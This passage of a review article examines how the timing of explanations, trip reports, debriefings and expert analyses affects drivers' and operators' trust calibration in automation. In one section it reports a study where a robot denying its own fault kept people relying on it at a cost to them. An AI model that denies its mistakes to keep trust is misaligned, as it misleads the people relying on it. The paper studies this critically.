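Viewers chose to rely on the car in about 37 per cent of cases when the explanation was accurate, 24 per cent when its reason was wrong and 16 per cent when all of it was wrong. Kaufman and colleagues find it surprising that confidence in the driving fell although the driving was identical. The drop may be more reasonable than it looks, because a car that confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist could have a fault in its perception, and the next such error might affect the steering.

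These results suggest that explaining too early can do harm. A second after a drift, the software may not have enough data to distinguish a lost lane marking from an accidental override. A wrong explanation could do more damage than the drift did if the driver notices the error, and may teach them a false rule about when the car fails if they don't. Apart from any effect on persuasion, waiting until Monday would allow time for a better diagnosis. It remains unclear how much harm a wrong explanation does compared with silence, because every video in the study had an explanation.

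### When repair makes trust less accurate

A repair succeeds if it raises trust, but it improves calibration only if it brings trust closer to what the system can do. When a simulated robot gave the message "This exit is closer", significantly more people followed it, even though its exit was about as far away as the marked one. They suffered no harm because the robot did lead to an exit, but the message would have been just as persuasive if it had led to a locked door.

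The ideal reasoner described earlier would have been harder to persuade, because after starting with no opinion and seeing one detour, it would put the chance of good guidance next time at 1/3. That is a poor reason to follow the robot when a marked exit is in view. The 24 per cent rate of following without a message may therefore have been closer to the right level of reliance than the roughly 70 per cent rate after a late message.

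Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment allows a more exact check, because people earned points for their choices. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one cost 100, while a manual delivery always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it earned on average

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

People would have scored more points by delivering everything by hand, although that took more effort and nobody told them the robot's success rate. The robot needed to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to be worth sending. When trust was high, people sent it in at least 91 per cent of trials. Denying the mistake was the best way to keep trust high, and so the best way to keep people sending the robot, even though this lost them points. Mangalindan and colleagues warn against using denial when the robot is at fault.

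A message improves calibration when it is more likely to appear if the system deserves trust than if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a software update has cured a car's drifting. If the car apologises after every failure, the apology reveals nothing about the update and the chance stays at 30 per cent. Suppose instead that the car runs a test and reports a cure in 90 per cent of cases where the update worked and 10 per cent where it didn't. After such a report, the chance that the fault has gone is

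(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

The driver now has a good reason to trust the car more, whether the report comes on Friday or on Monday.

According to *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), an apology can comfort the person, restore the offender's standing, or provide information that helps the person adjust their trust and expectations. For example, an apology that admits lane centring doesn't work on worn markings might lower a driver's trust on roads with worn markings and restore it on others. An experimenter who recorded only the average trust rating could easily conclude that the apology had failed.

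The risk of repairing trust too well may grow as cars become better at conversation. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore a driver's acceptance of the car before its driving improves. Feng recommends judging repair by how people later choose to use each of the car's functions, as well as by their immediate reactions. For lane centring, that would mean giving drivers the same message after a fault engineers have fixed and after one they haven't. If drivers went back to using the system equally often in both cases, the message would have repaired their trust without calibrating it.

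## Do people blame the right cause when results arrive late?

When a car drifts out of its lane, the driver knows which event needs explaining. In other situations, people see only the final result of a series of decisions, some their own and some made or recommended by machines. They may then lose trust in the wrong machine, or in none of them. Some experiments suggest that this happens, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because most of it compares people who learn the result with people who never do, rather than people who learn it early with people who learn it late.

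### One broken sheet of glass, three decisions

Suppose a van with a Level 2 system is carrying sheets of glass to a building site. The navigation system picks a rough minor road, the driver sets the cruise control to 90 km/h, and the adaptive cruise control brakes hard behind a tractor. When the driver opens the van, one sheet is broken. The road, the speed or the braking could have broken it, and the result alone doesn't show which. Working out which step deserves the blame or the credit is called the credit-assignment problem. Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, defines temporal credit assignment as the process that links a delayed outcome to each action in a sequence.

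A longer chain makes the problem worse. Suppose each decision has an independent 10 per cent chance of being bad enough to break the glass. If there were *n* decisions and the glass is broken, the chance that any particular decision was bad is

0.1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This probability is 100 per cent with one decision, 37 per cent with three, and 15 per cent with ten, which is not much higher than before the van set off. The driver learns more from an intact load, because it shows that none of the decisions was wrong.

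The driver could narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as taking a smoother road at the same speed. A driver who changes the road, the speed and the cruise control at once may deliver the next load safely but won't know which change helped.

Results can be late for two reasons, according to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Sometimes later decisions also affect the outcome, as they do in the van. Other times the outcome is already settled, but people don't learn of it until later and have to ignore everything they did in between. An investigator's report on a drift is late for the second reason, since the driver's trips after the drift didn't cause it.

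The survey notes that most learning algorithms take a shortcut and give more credit to the latest actions. A van driver who did this would blame the braking if it happened last. People don't always take this shortcut. Gonzalez's laboratory gave people a navigation task with delayed feedback. A model that credited every decision equally matched their choices better than two models based on a standard learning algorithm. Those two models did worse than people at first but eventually outperformed them.

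Blaming all three decisions equally is reasonable after one broken sheet, when each has the same 37 per cent chance of being bad. After many deliveries it becomes a disadvantage, because a driver who always spreads the blame equally will lose as much trust in a good navigation system as in a faulty cruise control.

### Two advisers and one score

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval battle game. Players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, two AI advisers, DefenseAI for defence and OffenseAI for attack, recommended how many to launch. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. Each aircraft lasted no more than two minutes, so a player who launched them all at once soon had none left.

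At the end of the game, the screen showed the player's final score, which rose with damage to the enemy carrier and fell with damage to their own. Negative scores appeared as zero. Thirty people took part, and Parakh and Feigh analysed the results of 26, each of whom played six games after two practice rounds.

Players scored best when they launched their defenders late and a few at a time, but DefenseAI tended to recommend launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, but Parakh and Feigh report that the timing of attacks had less effect on the score. A player who correctly identified the cause of a bad game would therefore have overridden DefenseAI more often.

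Parakh and Feigh report that after a bad game, players who kept the same defensive approach often switched from early attacks to late ones. Players also moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), although the difference was not significant for milder results (p = 0.135). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on having too few defenders, so they held aircraft back from the attack without changing how they defended. In effect, the players rejected OffenseAI's advice when DefenseAI's was doing more damage. This would fit research by Brailsford and others, which Parakh and Feigh cite, in which people tended to share out responsibility for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones.

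However, the main statistical test of the switch to later attacks does not seem to measure switching. It covers pairs of consecutive games in which a player kept the same defensive approach. Converting the published coefficients back into numbers of games gives a total of only 27 of a possible 130 pairs.

| Result of the first game in the pair | Player attacked early in that game | Player attacked late in that game |
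|---|---|---|
| Bad | 11 | 2 |
| Good | 4 | 10 |

These totals reproduce the published test statistic of 9.18. The model's fitted value for early attackers after a bad game is 5.5, which is half of 11, as it would be if the model had averaged the players who changed their timing with those who kept it. The totals therefore can't be counts of switches alone. The significant result (p = 0.002) seems to show that early attacks were more common in bad games, not that players changed their timing more often after losing.

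The same totals make the switch to later attacks look more reasonable. Eleven of the 15 games with early attacks went badly, compared with 2 of the 12 with late attacks. The difficulty of the games might explain this pattern, but a player who noticed it would have had a reason to attack later.

Several features of the experiment also make it hard to blame the delay for players' mistakes. No group received immediate feedback on each decision, and a stressful game with two advisers might produce the same errors even with instant feedback. Feedback was only partly delayed, because a running score for both sides stayed on the screen and players could watch the battle. The games varied in difficulty, and both advisers were poorly trained in the easy games, so players may have changed tactics because the next game looked different. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that they identified the best strategy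 from scores in these games and did not prove it was optimal.

Parakh and Feigh also infer players' beliefs from their moves. After each game, players rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5 and described any advice they thought had been wrong, but Parakh and Feigh did not analyse the descriptions and report no results for trust. A player who attacked later may have trusted OffenseAI as much as before.

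The closest equivalent for drivers might be an insurer's monthly safety score that combines the driver's steering with the car's. If the score falls, the driver has to guess whether to correct their own steering or the car's. The naval game results make it plausible that drivers would guess wrong, but they don't establish how often that would happen or whether a daily score would help.

### When a result follows every decision

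It is much easier for people to work out what caused a result when they make one decision at a time, know what the machine advised and then see the result. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind, with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then went through the same couples again with predictions from an AI that was right about 79 per cent of the time, and could revise their estimates. Half of the groups learned the actual outcome after each revision, and the others never did.

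Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, using the formula

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate).

Suppose someone starts at 40 per cent and the AI predicts 80. Moving to 60 gives a weight of 0.5, and moving to 80 gives 1. Moving past the AI's prediction to 90 gives 1.25, and moving away from it to 30 gives −0.25. Ahn and colleagues call this weight behavioural trust, but it measures reliance.

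Feedback increased the weight participants gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Some participants also saw which factors had led the AI to its prediction, but these explanations had no consistent effect. Accuracy improved less than reliance did. It rose by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, and the improvement in the second was not statistically significant.

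Ahn and colleagues attribute this gap to feedback making people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8 to 21 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 per cent. They treat going beyond the prediction as overtrust, but people may have learned from the feedback to make bolder estimates, since a couple either wants a second date or doesn't and the feedback is therefore always 0 or 100 per cent. In the paper's analysis, accuracy kept improving until people moved about twice as far as the AI's prediction, so much of this overshooting probably helped.

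After feedback revealed that the AI's advice had made an estimate worse, people relied on the AI less when making an estimate for the next couple. People without feedback, who couldn't know that the advice had made their estimate worse, showed no such drop. Ahn and colleagues conclude that, apart from these drops, reliance grew over time with feedback. Their main statistic for this shows only that people who followed the AI closely for one couple tended to do so for the next, which could happen without any growth. The higher average reliance in the feedback groups is better evidence, because nothing distinguished them from the other groups until the first result appeared.

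People who relied on the AI less after harmful advice correctly blamed it, since they could compare their own first estimate and the AI's with the outcome. But they may still have reduced their reliance too much. An AI that is right 79 per cent of the time will sometimes mislead people, and those who relied on it less afterwards made larger errors on the next couple.

Without feedback, people may fail to notice even an adviser that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions, on topics such as physics and probability, with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without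 feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent.

This could be because the questions were so hard that people couldn't tell whether an answer was right, and so couldn't use it to judge the assistant. When 90 other students answered the questions alone, they were right only 47 per cent of the time, although there were just two options.

Feedback increased reliance on the AI in the dating experiments, which was usually right, and reduced reliance on the assistant that was always wrong. In both cases, reliance moved closer to what the system's accuracy justified. But neither study varied the delay. To test its effect, an experimenter could show one group the correct answer after each question and another group all the correct answers at the end, then compare how much each group relied on the assistant for a new question.

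### Systems that respond slowly

Sometimes the delay comes from the system itself. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds of delay in controlling a changing process such as a fire. Dead time is the wait before the system starts to respond to a decision. A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect. An information delay is the wait before people learn about an effect that has already happened. People experience all three as a gap between a decision and its result, and need extra information to tell them apart.

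Brehmer and Nählinder (2004), in *Achieving what cannot be done*, report that people in earlier experiments coped with time constants but had considerable problems with dead time and late reports. This may be because people could see the effect of the time constants on the screen, as fire crews travelled across a map, but had to infer the other delays. Brehmer and Nählinder wanted to know whether people had learned how long the crews took or were just sending as many as they could.

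Ten students acted as fire chiefs for a simulated forest of 324 squares, with eight crews stationed around a base in the middle. The map changed every 20 seconds, and a crew could move one square per update. One crew could reach a fire near the base before it spread. A distant fire would be burning in four squares by the time help arrived, so the student had to send four crews to where the fire was going to be. Each student worked through 28 scenarios, 16 of which tested these two kinds of fire.

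| | Close fires | Distant fires |
|---|---|---|
| Crews needed | 1 | 4 |
| Crews sent, on average | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Squares lost with correct commands | 1 | 4 |
| Squares lost, on average | 1 | 5.7 |

The students sent three times as many crews to nearby fires as were needed. They sent enough crews to distant fires but still lost more forest than necessary, probably because they put some crews in the wrong places. They also moved nearly all their crews around the map before any fire had started, which reduced the need to predict travel times.

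In a second experiment, Brehmer and Nählinder prevented 40 students from moving crews in advance. These students did not adjust the number of crews to the fire, and they performed worse. The students in the first experiment had apparently found a way round the delay without learning how long it was.

Brehmer and Elg found that students did not improve significantly during practice with feedback. They gave 46 students 60 practice fires and told them at once when their commands were right. When the commands were wrong, the students had to watch a demonstration of the correct solution. The students tended to send more crews than necessary, which Brehmer and Elg call a "better safe than sorry" rule.

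These experiments measured control rather than trust, and the students had no automation to blame. They still suggest how an operator might misjudge a slow automatic system. Suppose an automatic controller in a process plant turns up the heat, and the temperature takes ten minutes to respond. After five minutes the operator sees no change, assumes the controller has failed and adds more heat by hand. The temperature then rises too far, and the operator may blame the controller, although it would have reached the right temperature without the extra heat. If the extra heat is small and the temperature ends up about right, the operator may take credit for the result and go on adding heat for years without finding out that it was unnecessary.

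Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found similar errors in people managing a simulated supply chain. They overlooked orders they had placed but not yet received, ordered too much, and then blamed outside events for the resulting swings in stock. An operator who makes the same mistake with an automatic system might blame the machine.

This research applies better to process plants than to lane centring, because a car responds to steering almost at once. When a driver learns why a car drifted two months after it happened, the effect was immediate and only the explanation was late. A system that manages a car's battery on a long trip would be a closer match, because the effect of a poor decision in the first hour may not show until the last.

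### Changing only the delay

In the simplest experiments on delay, people press a key and judge whether it makes a shape light up on a screen. The longer the delay, the weaker the link seems, and even two seconds can weaken it. But the effect depends on what people expect. If they think a cause should take time to work, a result that comes too soon can also seem unrelated. An expert report avoids part of this problem by stating the cause, so the driver doesn't have to infer it from the timing.

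Results are mixed in more complex tasks. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked people to control a stock when their own actions also changed the disturbances affecting it. Performance was worse when these side effects were stronger, but Diehl could not show that it was worse when delays were longer. Researchers usually cite a later study, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), as evidence that delays do harm performance.

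*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2018) is the clearest test of delay in a control task. Rahmandad and Gary randomly assigned 249 people to run a simulated service company with short or long delays between decisions and results, and with or without random noise in its profits. Participants chose pay levels and how to organize work over four rounds of 24 simulated quarters, then chose a final strategy. A low-cost strategy produced a modest profit. Investing in skilled staff cost money at first but was 50 per cent more profitable in the long run.

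Longer delays pushed people towards the low-cost strategy and significantly reduced the performance of the strategies they chose (p < 0.01). However, delay, noise and personal characteristics together explained only 7 per cent of the variation in performance.

The experiment doesn't show that people blamed the wrong decision. With a long delay, more of each round passed before the investment paid off, so even a careful learner would have seen less evidence in its favour. The delay also postponed the benefits themselves, whereas a late report on an automation failure postpones only when people learn about it.

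Experience may not protect people from these mistakes. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, report that managers were more confident than other participants in their existing beliefs, and did worse when the task did not fit those beliefs. Experienced operators might likewise hold on to a wrong explanation longer than novices, though the study did not involve automation.

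Computer simulations suggest that a delay does most harm when people are wrong about its length. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of feedback delay on learning*, tested four learning rules on a simple resource-allocation task. All four found the best solution when they assumed the correct delay, but with the wrong delay they learned much more slowly and in many cases never found it. Similarly, a driver told in May that the car "recently had a steering fault" would be unsure which trip the message meant, unless it also gave the date and the road.

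## Does feedback after the drive or mission improve calibration?

At the end of a trip, the driver has time to read a report and still remembers what happened. Experiments suggest that such feedback can improve later driving and make people feel they understand an automated car better. No known experiment has compared people's trust before and after such feedback with what the system could do, so it is unknown whether the feedback makes their trust more accurate.

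### Moving explanations to a quieter time

People often hand a task to a machine because they are too busy to do it themselves. An explanation that arrives while the machine is working takes up some of the attention the machine was supposed to free, and in an emergency people may have none to spare. The explanation could be given at another time instead. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) describes Miller's 2018 proposal that military operators look at explanations of an AI's decisions during the debriefing they already hold after each mission.

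Planning before a drive or mission can do some of what feedback does afterwards. Suppose a supervisor and a drone crew agree that the drone will fly to an area for an hour, search it for an hour, and stay longer only if it finds a target. After 45 minutes the supervisor knows roughly where the drone is and why, without receiving any message. If it is still there after two and a quarter hours, it has probably found something. Similarly, a car could warn its driver before setting off that lane centring needs visible markings and that the route includes roadworks with no markings. This fits the result in *The more you know*, where drivers who had learned the reason for a malfunction in advance showed no significant drop in trust.

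A debriefing can change what people expect from the automation next time. In design guidelines, Barber, a scientist at the company SoarTech, proposes spreading explanations over the periods before, during and after a task, because operators have little capacity to learn how a machine works while they are busy with it. The guidelines don't establish how much people learn from an explanation at each stage. Du and colleagues compared explanations given before and after a car acted, but their "after" meant within a second of the action, so their comparison doesn't settle this.

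The main objection to feedback after the drive or mission is that people may already have acted on a wrong belief by the time they hear the explanation. How much this matters depends on how many decisions they make in the meantime. An operator who is debriefed after every mission hears what went wrong before making any decisions about the next one, but a driver whose car drifts ten minutes into an hour's journey has to decide at once whether to keep using the system.

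Suppose lane centring fails on 5 per cent of drives, and a driver who has wrongly taken the blame for a drift no longer watches the road. If the driver makes one more trip before reading the explanation, the chance of meeting a failure unprepared is 5 per cent. If the driver makes ten, it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

An explanation that evening therefore carries much less risk than one a week later, even if the driver learns equally well from both.

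The driver also has to want the explanation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti et al., 2017) treats an explanation as a way to bring a person's understanding of a task closer to the machine's. People who think they already understand the machine have no reason to ask for one. A driver who is certain that their own hand switched off the automated steering may never open an app that would show otherwise. A compulsory debriefing avoids this problem, but private drivers don't have one.

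### What debriefings do for teams

There is good evidence that debriefings improve performance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples totalling 2,136 people. Debriefings improved effectiveness by an average of about 25 per cent over control groups. The standardized effect was 0.67, so the average person who had a debriefing did better than about three quarters of those who had not.

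However, better performance doesn't imply better calibrated trust. A crew might learn to communicate more clearly and complete the next mission faster while still misjudging how reliable their drone is. No known study of debriefings in aviation or the armed forces has measured whether trust in automation became more accurate.

Talking about a failure can also lead a whole team to the wrong conclusion. If a senior officer blames the operator and everyone agrees, several people, rather than just one, will trust a faulty system too much. Team members may also discuss a small fault so often that they come to see it as normal.

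Recorded data could guard against this. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a debriefing in which software reviews a mission's logs. During the mission, the software estimates how much people trust the robots, but each robot or person may hold only part of the data. Afterwards, it can use the combined logs to correct those estimates. If there is time, team members can also describe how their trust varied. The software also simulates other courses of action to check whether its recommendations were the best available.

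Correcting the software's estimate of someone's trust does not correct the trust itself. If the software estimated an operator's trust at 60 out of 100 and the operator reports 80, the software can correct its estimate, but the operator may still trust the robot too much. Showing people the results of the simulations could help them more. A simulation might show that a car would have left its lane even if the driver had not touched the wheel, so the driver would learn that the system was at fault. This only works if the simulation reproduces the failure correctly, and nobody has yet tested the proposal's effect on trust.

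### Trip reports for distracted drivers

The best-known experiment on feedback after a drive concerns the driver's own mistakes. In *Mitigating driver distraction with retrospective and concurrent feedback*, Donmez, Boyle and Lee (2008) tested 48 people aged 18 to 21 in a simulator. Each made four drives of about seven minutes behind a car that braked ten times per drive. They also did a touchscreen task that was as distracting as looking through a music playlist.

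After each drive, 17 drivers saw a trip report. Its timeline showed red bars for incidents such as speeding or leaving the lane, green bars for good responses to braking, and orange or yellow bars for distraction. Drivers could select an incident to see how serious it was and how distracted they had been. If there were no incidents, they received a positive message instead. Another 14 saw the same report and also had live warnings from coloured strips that appeared on the touchscreen when they looked away from the road too long. The other 17 had no feedback.

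| Compared with no feedback | Trip report only | Trip report and live warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the car ahead braking, fourth drive | 0.34 s faster | 0.41 s faster |
| Length of glances at the road, all drives | No significant difference | 0.46 s longer |
| Perceived risk on a scale from 1 to 10, all drives | 1.96 lower | 2.02 lower |

At the speed limit of 73 km/h, a car travels about seven metres in 0.34 seconds, so the improvement could prevent a crash. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from almost zero to 0.67 seconds.

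The live warnings seem to have helped drivers watch the road, while the reports are the more likely cause of the faster reactions. The published differences imply that on the first drive, before anyone had seen a report, the group with live warnings reacted about 0.2 seconds more slowly than the group without feedback. By the fourth drive, the group with warnings was faster. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, live warnings alone lengthened glances at the road by 0.18 seconds. The 2008 experiment had no group with live warnings only, so its larger gain could have come from combining the two kinds of feedback or from four drives with warnings instead of one.

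It is also a partial test of whether a live signal helps people use a later report. Drivers who had both did not react significantly faster than those who had only the report, but with groups of 14 and 17 people, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

The feedback made drivers more confident as well as faster. They agreed that their driving had been safe after 57 per cent of drives with a trip report and 61 per cent with both kinds of feedback, but only 24 per cent with none. Some of this confidence looks misplaced. In the group with only a trip report, drivers called 39 of the 68 drives safe, but only 28 had no incident. In the combined group, they called 34 of the 56 safe, but only 18 had no incident. So the system must have recorded an incident in at least 27 of the drives that drivers called safe. Many of these incidents may have been minor, such as crossing the lane line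 for less than a second and a half. Donmez and colleagues do not give the number of incidents for the group without feedback, so we can't tell whether that group's lower confidence was more accurate.

These results concern distraction, so they are not direct evidence about trust in automation. The right response to a report on distraction is nearly always to look at the road more, but the right response to an automation failure depends on whether the driver, the system or the road was to blame. The system can also measure a driver's gaze much more easily than it can determine why a car drifted.

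The finding that people can take in a short report after a drive and use it on the next one probably generalises. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because each report came soon after the drive it described and only a few minutes before the next. Participants had little time to forget, so the study did not test the effect of delay.

### Will drivers read the report?

Drivers may prefer to get feedback after they have parked. Roberts, Ghazizadeh and Lee (2012), in *Warn me now or inform me later*, concluded that drivers find detailed information after a drive more acceptable than sounds and visual alerts during it. The two systems differed in content as well as timing, so drivers may have preferred the later feedback because it was more detailed. In the 2008 experiment, drivers considered both kinds of feedback useful. They also found the trip report satisfying, but their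 satisfaction with the live warnings was not clearly above neutral.

Accepting a report in a laboratory is easier than continuing to open reports at home. Donmez and colleagues describe a study by Toledo and Lotan in which drivers could look up their recent trips on a personal web page for five months. Their driving became safer at first, but the effect faded as they visited the page less often. If drivers treated reports on automation the same way, they would read most of them in the first weeks of ownership and miss the explanation of a failure a year later. Acceptance is also a poor measure of calibration, since drivers might well prefer a flattering report to an accurate one.

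### Replaying an automated drive

The closest test with an automated car is an experiment in Schneider's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*. Forty people sat in a stationary simulator and watched a film of a drive through Stuttgart. The car met eight obstacles, including a closed lane and a delivery driver who stepped into the road. Half of the passengers saw live explanations through lights, text and symbols projected onto the view ahead, while the others saw only the drive.

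Everyone then tried a phone app that showed the route on a map and marked each of the eight situations. Selecting a situation showed a written reason for the car's action and a short video of it. Passengers answered the same questions on 1-to-7 scales before and after using the app.

| Rating | No live explanation: after the drive | No live explanation: after the app | Live explanation: after the drive | Live explanation: after the app |
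|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and ease of use | 5.15 | 5.93 | 5.82 | 6.05 |
| Feeling of control | 2.70 | 3.40 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| Feeling of safety | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.45 | 5.62 |

The app significantly improved the understanding score only for passengers who had received no live explanation, bringing them to about the same level as those who had. In interviews, 14 of these 20 passengers called the app helpful, compared with 6 of the 20 who had seen explanations during the drive. An explanation afterwards may therefore make up for the lack of one during the drive, but add little for people who think they already understand.

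These scores came from participants' opinions of how easy the car was to understand and use. Nobody tested whether participants could predict what the car would do next. No group answered the questions twice without using the app, so some of the rise may have come from extra time to think or from repeating the questionnaire.

Using the app after the drive made both groups feel that they had been more in control during it, although they had never been able to influence it. This is a reason for caution about relying on such ratings. A replay might also raise people's trust without giving them a good reason for it. Schneider did not measure trust, and the car in this experiment drove without a failure. A replay of a drift would have to identify what went wrong, which is harder than stating that the car stopped for a pedestrian.

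### Trust in an AI adviser, measured over several days

Fer and colleagues measured trust over five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, 53 people examined 30 images and decided whether each one showed soldiers. They had up to 30 seconds to choose an answer, then saw an AI's recommendation for five seconds and made a final decision. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 at the start and after every ten images.

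Participants received feedback the day after each session. Everyone saw a ranking with their own score and the highest and lowest scores. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw how accurate they, the AI and their final decisions had been. A third saw six of the images again, each with the correct answer and an explanation of the AI's recommendation in terms of probabilities.

The researchers then used a decision tree to predict people's trust ratings from 12 variables. A decision tree repeatedly splits cases into groups based on the values of their variables. It explained 69.9 per cent of the variation in ratings. To find out which variables mattered, the researchers removed each one in turn and retrained the model.

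| Variable removed | Variation explained | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust | 52.0% | −18.0 |
| Participant's identity | 60.7% | −9.2 |
| Type of feedback | 67.8% | −2.1 |
| Summary of performance feedback | 70.4% | +0.5 |
| Summary of explained cases | 70.5% | +0.6 |

Initial trust and the participant's identity were by far the most useful predictors. Removing either variable that summarized the feedback slightly improved the model.

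This analysis does not establish that feedback has little effect on trust. Each summary was a running total of the difference between the AI's errors and the participant's in the feedback, so it was always zero for participants who had not received that kind of feedback. Fer and colleagues think this is probably why the summaries made the model worse, and plan to analyse each group separately. The listed range of values also starts at zero, so the summaries may have recorded the size of the difference but not whether the AI or the participant did better. If so, they could not distinguish feedback that should raise trust from feedback that should lower it.

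Identity helps to predict a rating because some people choose higher numbers than others throughout, whether or not feedback changes their minds. The model could use identity only if it had already learned from other ratings by the same person. If one person's trust rises from 2 to 3 after feedback and another's rises from 5 to 6, initial trust predicts most of the difference between their final ratings, although the feedback moved both by the same amount.

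The researchers also left ratings from the first session out of the training data because they varied so much, but kept each person's first rating as a separate variable. Leaving these ratings out made the model more stable, but it removed most of the ratings from before anyone had received feedback, when people were still forming an opinion of the AI.

Everyone received their feedback the following day, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The analysis also doesn't compare trust with the AI's accuracy, which would be necessary to judge calibration, though the same data might still help to do so. For instance, if the AI was more accurate than a participant, the performance scores should have raised that person's trust if it was too low for the AI's accuracy and lowered it if it was too high.

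### Does waiting help people learn?

Research on training compares immediate and delayed feedback more directly, though it measures learning instead of trust. Immediate feedback may stop people from memorizing their mistakes. Delayed feedback may give people time to forget a wrong answer before they see the correct one, and it also has them review the material after a gap, which tends to help memory.

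Results often depend on when researchers test people. *Designing Effective Feedback in Adaptive Training Systems* (Landsberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) cites two studies, from 1962 and 1989, in which feedback after every attempt improved performance during practice but worsened it on a later retention test. This is probably because people come to depend on the feedback. They can correct each attempt without learning to notice their own errors, so they struggle once the feedback stops. Similarly, Abe and Richardson found that early collision alarms left drivers slow to react when an alarm failed to sound.

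The best timing for feedback also depends on the setting. In their 1988 meta-analysis of 53 studies of verbal learning, Kulik and Kulik found that immediate feedback usually worked better with real classroom quizzes, while delayed feedback usually worked better in laboratory experiments on learning the content of a test. The review is old and doesn't cover automation, but it is a good reason to doubt any general rule about delay.

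Landsberg and colleagues trained 143 students to estimate which way ships seen through a simulated periscope were pointing. Half received feedback after each of their 90 training estimates, and the others after every 15. Some saw the size of each error, while others saw what share of their estimates fell within certain ranges. After every estimate, about half of the students also saw an animation of their submarine either diving safely or hitting the ship. The students then took a test without feedback, followed by another with ships they had not seen before.

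The timing of feedback had no significant effect on accuracy in either test. The best comparison is among students who saw no animation, because the animation immediately showed whether an estimate was right, even when other feedback was delayed. In the first test, these students had an average error of 25.3 degrees after immediate feedback and 25.2 degrees after delayed feedback.

Students who had received delayed feedback answered faster in the first test, averaging 15.9 seconds compared with 19.1. This is weak evidence for a benefit, because the result just reached significance in a one-tailed test (p = 0.05) and a two-tailed test would give about 0.10. The difference also disappeared with unfamiliar ships.

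Landsberg and colleagues suggest that the delayed group was faster because it had thought harder about its feedback. That group viewed its feedback for 17 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds in the immediate group. But each delayed message covered 15 estimates. If these times are averages per message, the immediate group spent about 45 seconds on feedback for every 15 estimates, so it may have studied its feedback longer in total.

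Drivers have to learn both skills and facts. Prompt feedback could help them practise a skill, such as steering back into the lane after a drift. But they have to remember a fact, such as that lane centring fails on worn markings, when they are on a different road, perhaps weeks later. A test at the end of the same trip would measure whether drivers had understood the explanation, but not whether they would remember it later. Experimenters could instead ask drivers a week later which roads they would use the system on.

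The best interval between reports may also change with experience. Landsberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Guadagnoli and others in which people learning a complex task did better with frequent summaries at first and less frequent ones after more practice. A new owner might similarly benefit from a report after every drive, and an experienced one from a report every few weeks. That schedule would suit reports on routine performance better than reports of failures, since even an experienced driver needs to know about a serious fault before the next trip.

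The content of the feedback may matter more than a delay of a few hours. The animation reduced the average error in the first test from 25.3 to 22.5 degrees (p = 0.03, one-tailed), a larger difference than the delay made. Other training studies have found that people learn complex tasks better when feedback includes advice on how to do the task as well as the result. A driver who has felt the car drift already knows the result, so "Lane centring switched off at 18:42" would add little. An explanation such as "the camera lost the worn lane markings, and may do so again on similar roads" would help the driver decide where to use lane centring.

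## Does a later expert analysis of recorded data change trust?

Investigators can sometimes use a car's recorded data to identify the cause of a failure that the driver could only guess at. No known experiment has measured drivers' trust before and after giving them such a finding, so how much it changes their trust is unknown. Evidence from real crash investigations and from older experiments on how people respond to corrections suggests that late findings often fail to correct drivers' trust, partly because few drivers ever receive them.

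### What an event data recorder stores

An event data recorder stores technical data from the seconds around a crash. It is usually part of the unit that controls the air bags. The device keeps overwriting a short temporary memory and saves the contents only when something triggers it. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) defines the trigger under American rules as either a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or the firing of an air bag or similar restraint.

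The car that drifts out of its lane and comes back would leave no such record. A change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 g, and even an emergency stop on a dry road rarely exceeds 1 g. People who commented on the rule pointed out that hitting a pedestrian may not trigger the recorder either.

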